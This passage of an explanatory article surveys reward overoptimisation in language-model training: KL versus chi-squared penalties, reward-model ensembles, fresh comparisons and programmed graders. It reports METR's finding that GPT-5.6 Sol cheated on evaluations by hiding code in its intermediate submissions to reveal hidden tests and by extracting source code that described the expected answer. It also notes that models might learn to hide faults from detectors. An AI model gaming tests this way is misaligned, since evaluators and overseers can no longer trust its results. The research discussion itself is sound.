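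The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare behaviour far more heavily than KL does. Suppose a policy raises the probability of a strange answer from one in a million to 1%. The KL is 0.08 nats, about twice the KL for raising an ordinary answer from 10% to 20%. The chi-squared divergence is 100, compared with 0.11 for the ordinary answer.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the base policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. They chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, so a developer without access to that reward might do worse with either.

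The choice of penalty mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalties on changes in individual actions left patients no better off than under the base policy, because small changes in dose added up to very different glucose levels. A chi-squared penalty on the situations the policy reached and the actions it took in them cut the loss by about a third. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

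*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al., 2024) also argues that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overoptimisation. It replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence in a direct alignment method, a one-line change, and proves that the new method resists overoptimisation if the preference comparisons cover the behaviour of a good policy well enough.

To use these guarantees, the developer needs to know the proxy's correlation with a true reward that nobody observes. The bound also doesn't cover anything that the base policy never does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the example with $r=0.8$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2}=1.2$, their bound guarantees a true gain of 0.40, compared with 0.35 from the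 earlier bound. Both bounds become positive at the same point, so theirs doesn't guarantee a gain for any additional policy. Their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' in five simulated tasks, but it was designed to improve worst-case results.

Kwa and colleagues point to capping the score as a simpler precaution against heavy tails. A cap doesn't help with a reward model that prefers long answers, because the policy can still get the maximum score by writing them.

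### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

A developer can also train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores by averaging them or taking the lowest. In the selection example, averaging four models with independent errors raises the true quality of the best of 1,000 answers from 2.3 to 2.9. If half of each model's error variance is common to all four, the quality rises only to 2.5, and if they all make the same errors, there is no gain. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some mistakes, such as scoring long answers too highly. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation, and a study they cite by Eisenstein and colleagues concludes that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Razin and colleagues suggest another benefit, since several reward models are less likely than one to give all of a policy's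 answers nearly the same score.

Collecting new comparisons deals with shared mistakes more directly. As training changes the policy, the developer shows people its latest answers and retrains the reward model on their choices, much as an expert in DAgger labels the states a robot has reached. If answers have become too long, raters can choose shorter ones.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each new reward model starts a fresh curve with the same coefficients. Splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds then adds

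$$\beta d\log k$$

to the final true reward. Four rounds add about $1.4\,\beta d$, and sixteen add twice as much. The estimate must fail when the rounds become very short, and they didn't test it.

The Pythia experiment supports training reward models on the policy's own answers, although new comparisons can't correct a mistake that raters keep making. The reward model trained only on the policy's answers ranked them correctly 66.0% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the one trained only on the dataset. On the dataset's answers, it scored 63.0% and the other scored 76.2%, so a benchmark made of other models' answers would have favoured the reward model that was worse at ranking the policy's answers.

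### Programmed graders

Developers don't need a reward model where a program can check answers. Using the program avoids the errors that come from fitting a model to comparisons, and the program applies the same rule however much the policy changes. But passing the program's checks is still a proxy for doing the task. If honest attempts pass 30% of the time and an exploit always passes, reinforcement learning makes the exploit more likely as soon as the policy produces it.

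*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this kind of divergence in models that take images as well as text. Rewards rose without a proportional improvement in task performance, and in some set-ups the gains were concentrated in outputs that a separate check rejected. This happened even when the reward took the correct answer into account.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered the problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other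 public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Not at all | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
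| As successes | Over 270 | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from the model's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts. A developer who trained on the grader's verdicts alone would have rewarded the cheating along with the honest solutions. The evaluation doesn't show how the model came to cheat, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate of cheating.

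If training penalises every exploit that a detector finds, the detector becomes another proxy, because a model can still earn the reward by cheating in ways the detector misses. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models had far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to hide them. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the incentive to conceal intentions in that reasoning.

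### Gains in usefulness

Despite these failures, preference training has made language models more useful by most available measures. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions, with each of seven reward models, five existing ones and two of the paper's own.

| Test | Before | Lowest after | Highest after | Reward models that raised the score |
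|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 23.7 | 41.2 | 72.3 | 7 of 7 |
| WildBench | −0.9 | 13.7 | 37.1 | 7 of 7 |
| FollowBench | 89.7 | 90.3 | 92.9 | 7 of 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 42.3 | 37.3 | 62.0 | 3 of 7 |
| FoFo | 37.0 | 30.6 | 45.7 | 3 of 7 |

The first two tests and Arena-Hard cover general requests, and the other two cover instruction-following. All seven reward models produced large gains on AlpacaEval and WildBench, but four of them made the policy worse on Arena-Hard. The policy scored highest on every test in the table with the larger of the study's own two reward models. The smaller one came second on all but AlpacaEval and WildBench, where an existing model came second.

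These gains are compatible with the evidence for overoptimisation because the two come from different amounts of training. Developers usually stop training after a few passes through the prompts, when the true reward is often still rising. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, training on the same learned reward improved the policy slightly with a well-chosen penalty and ruined it without one.

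It is harder to establish whether the answers are better for the people who use them. Language models judge the answers on several of these tests, and they may share a reward model's bias toward long or confident answers. Human judges would avoid that overlap, but if they saw only what the original raters saw, they could also mistake the robotic hand's pose for a grasp.
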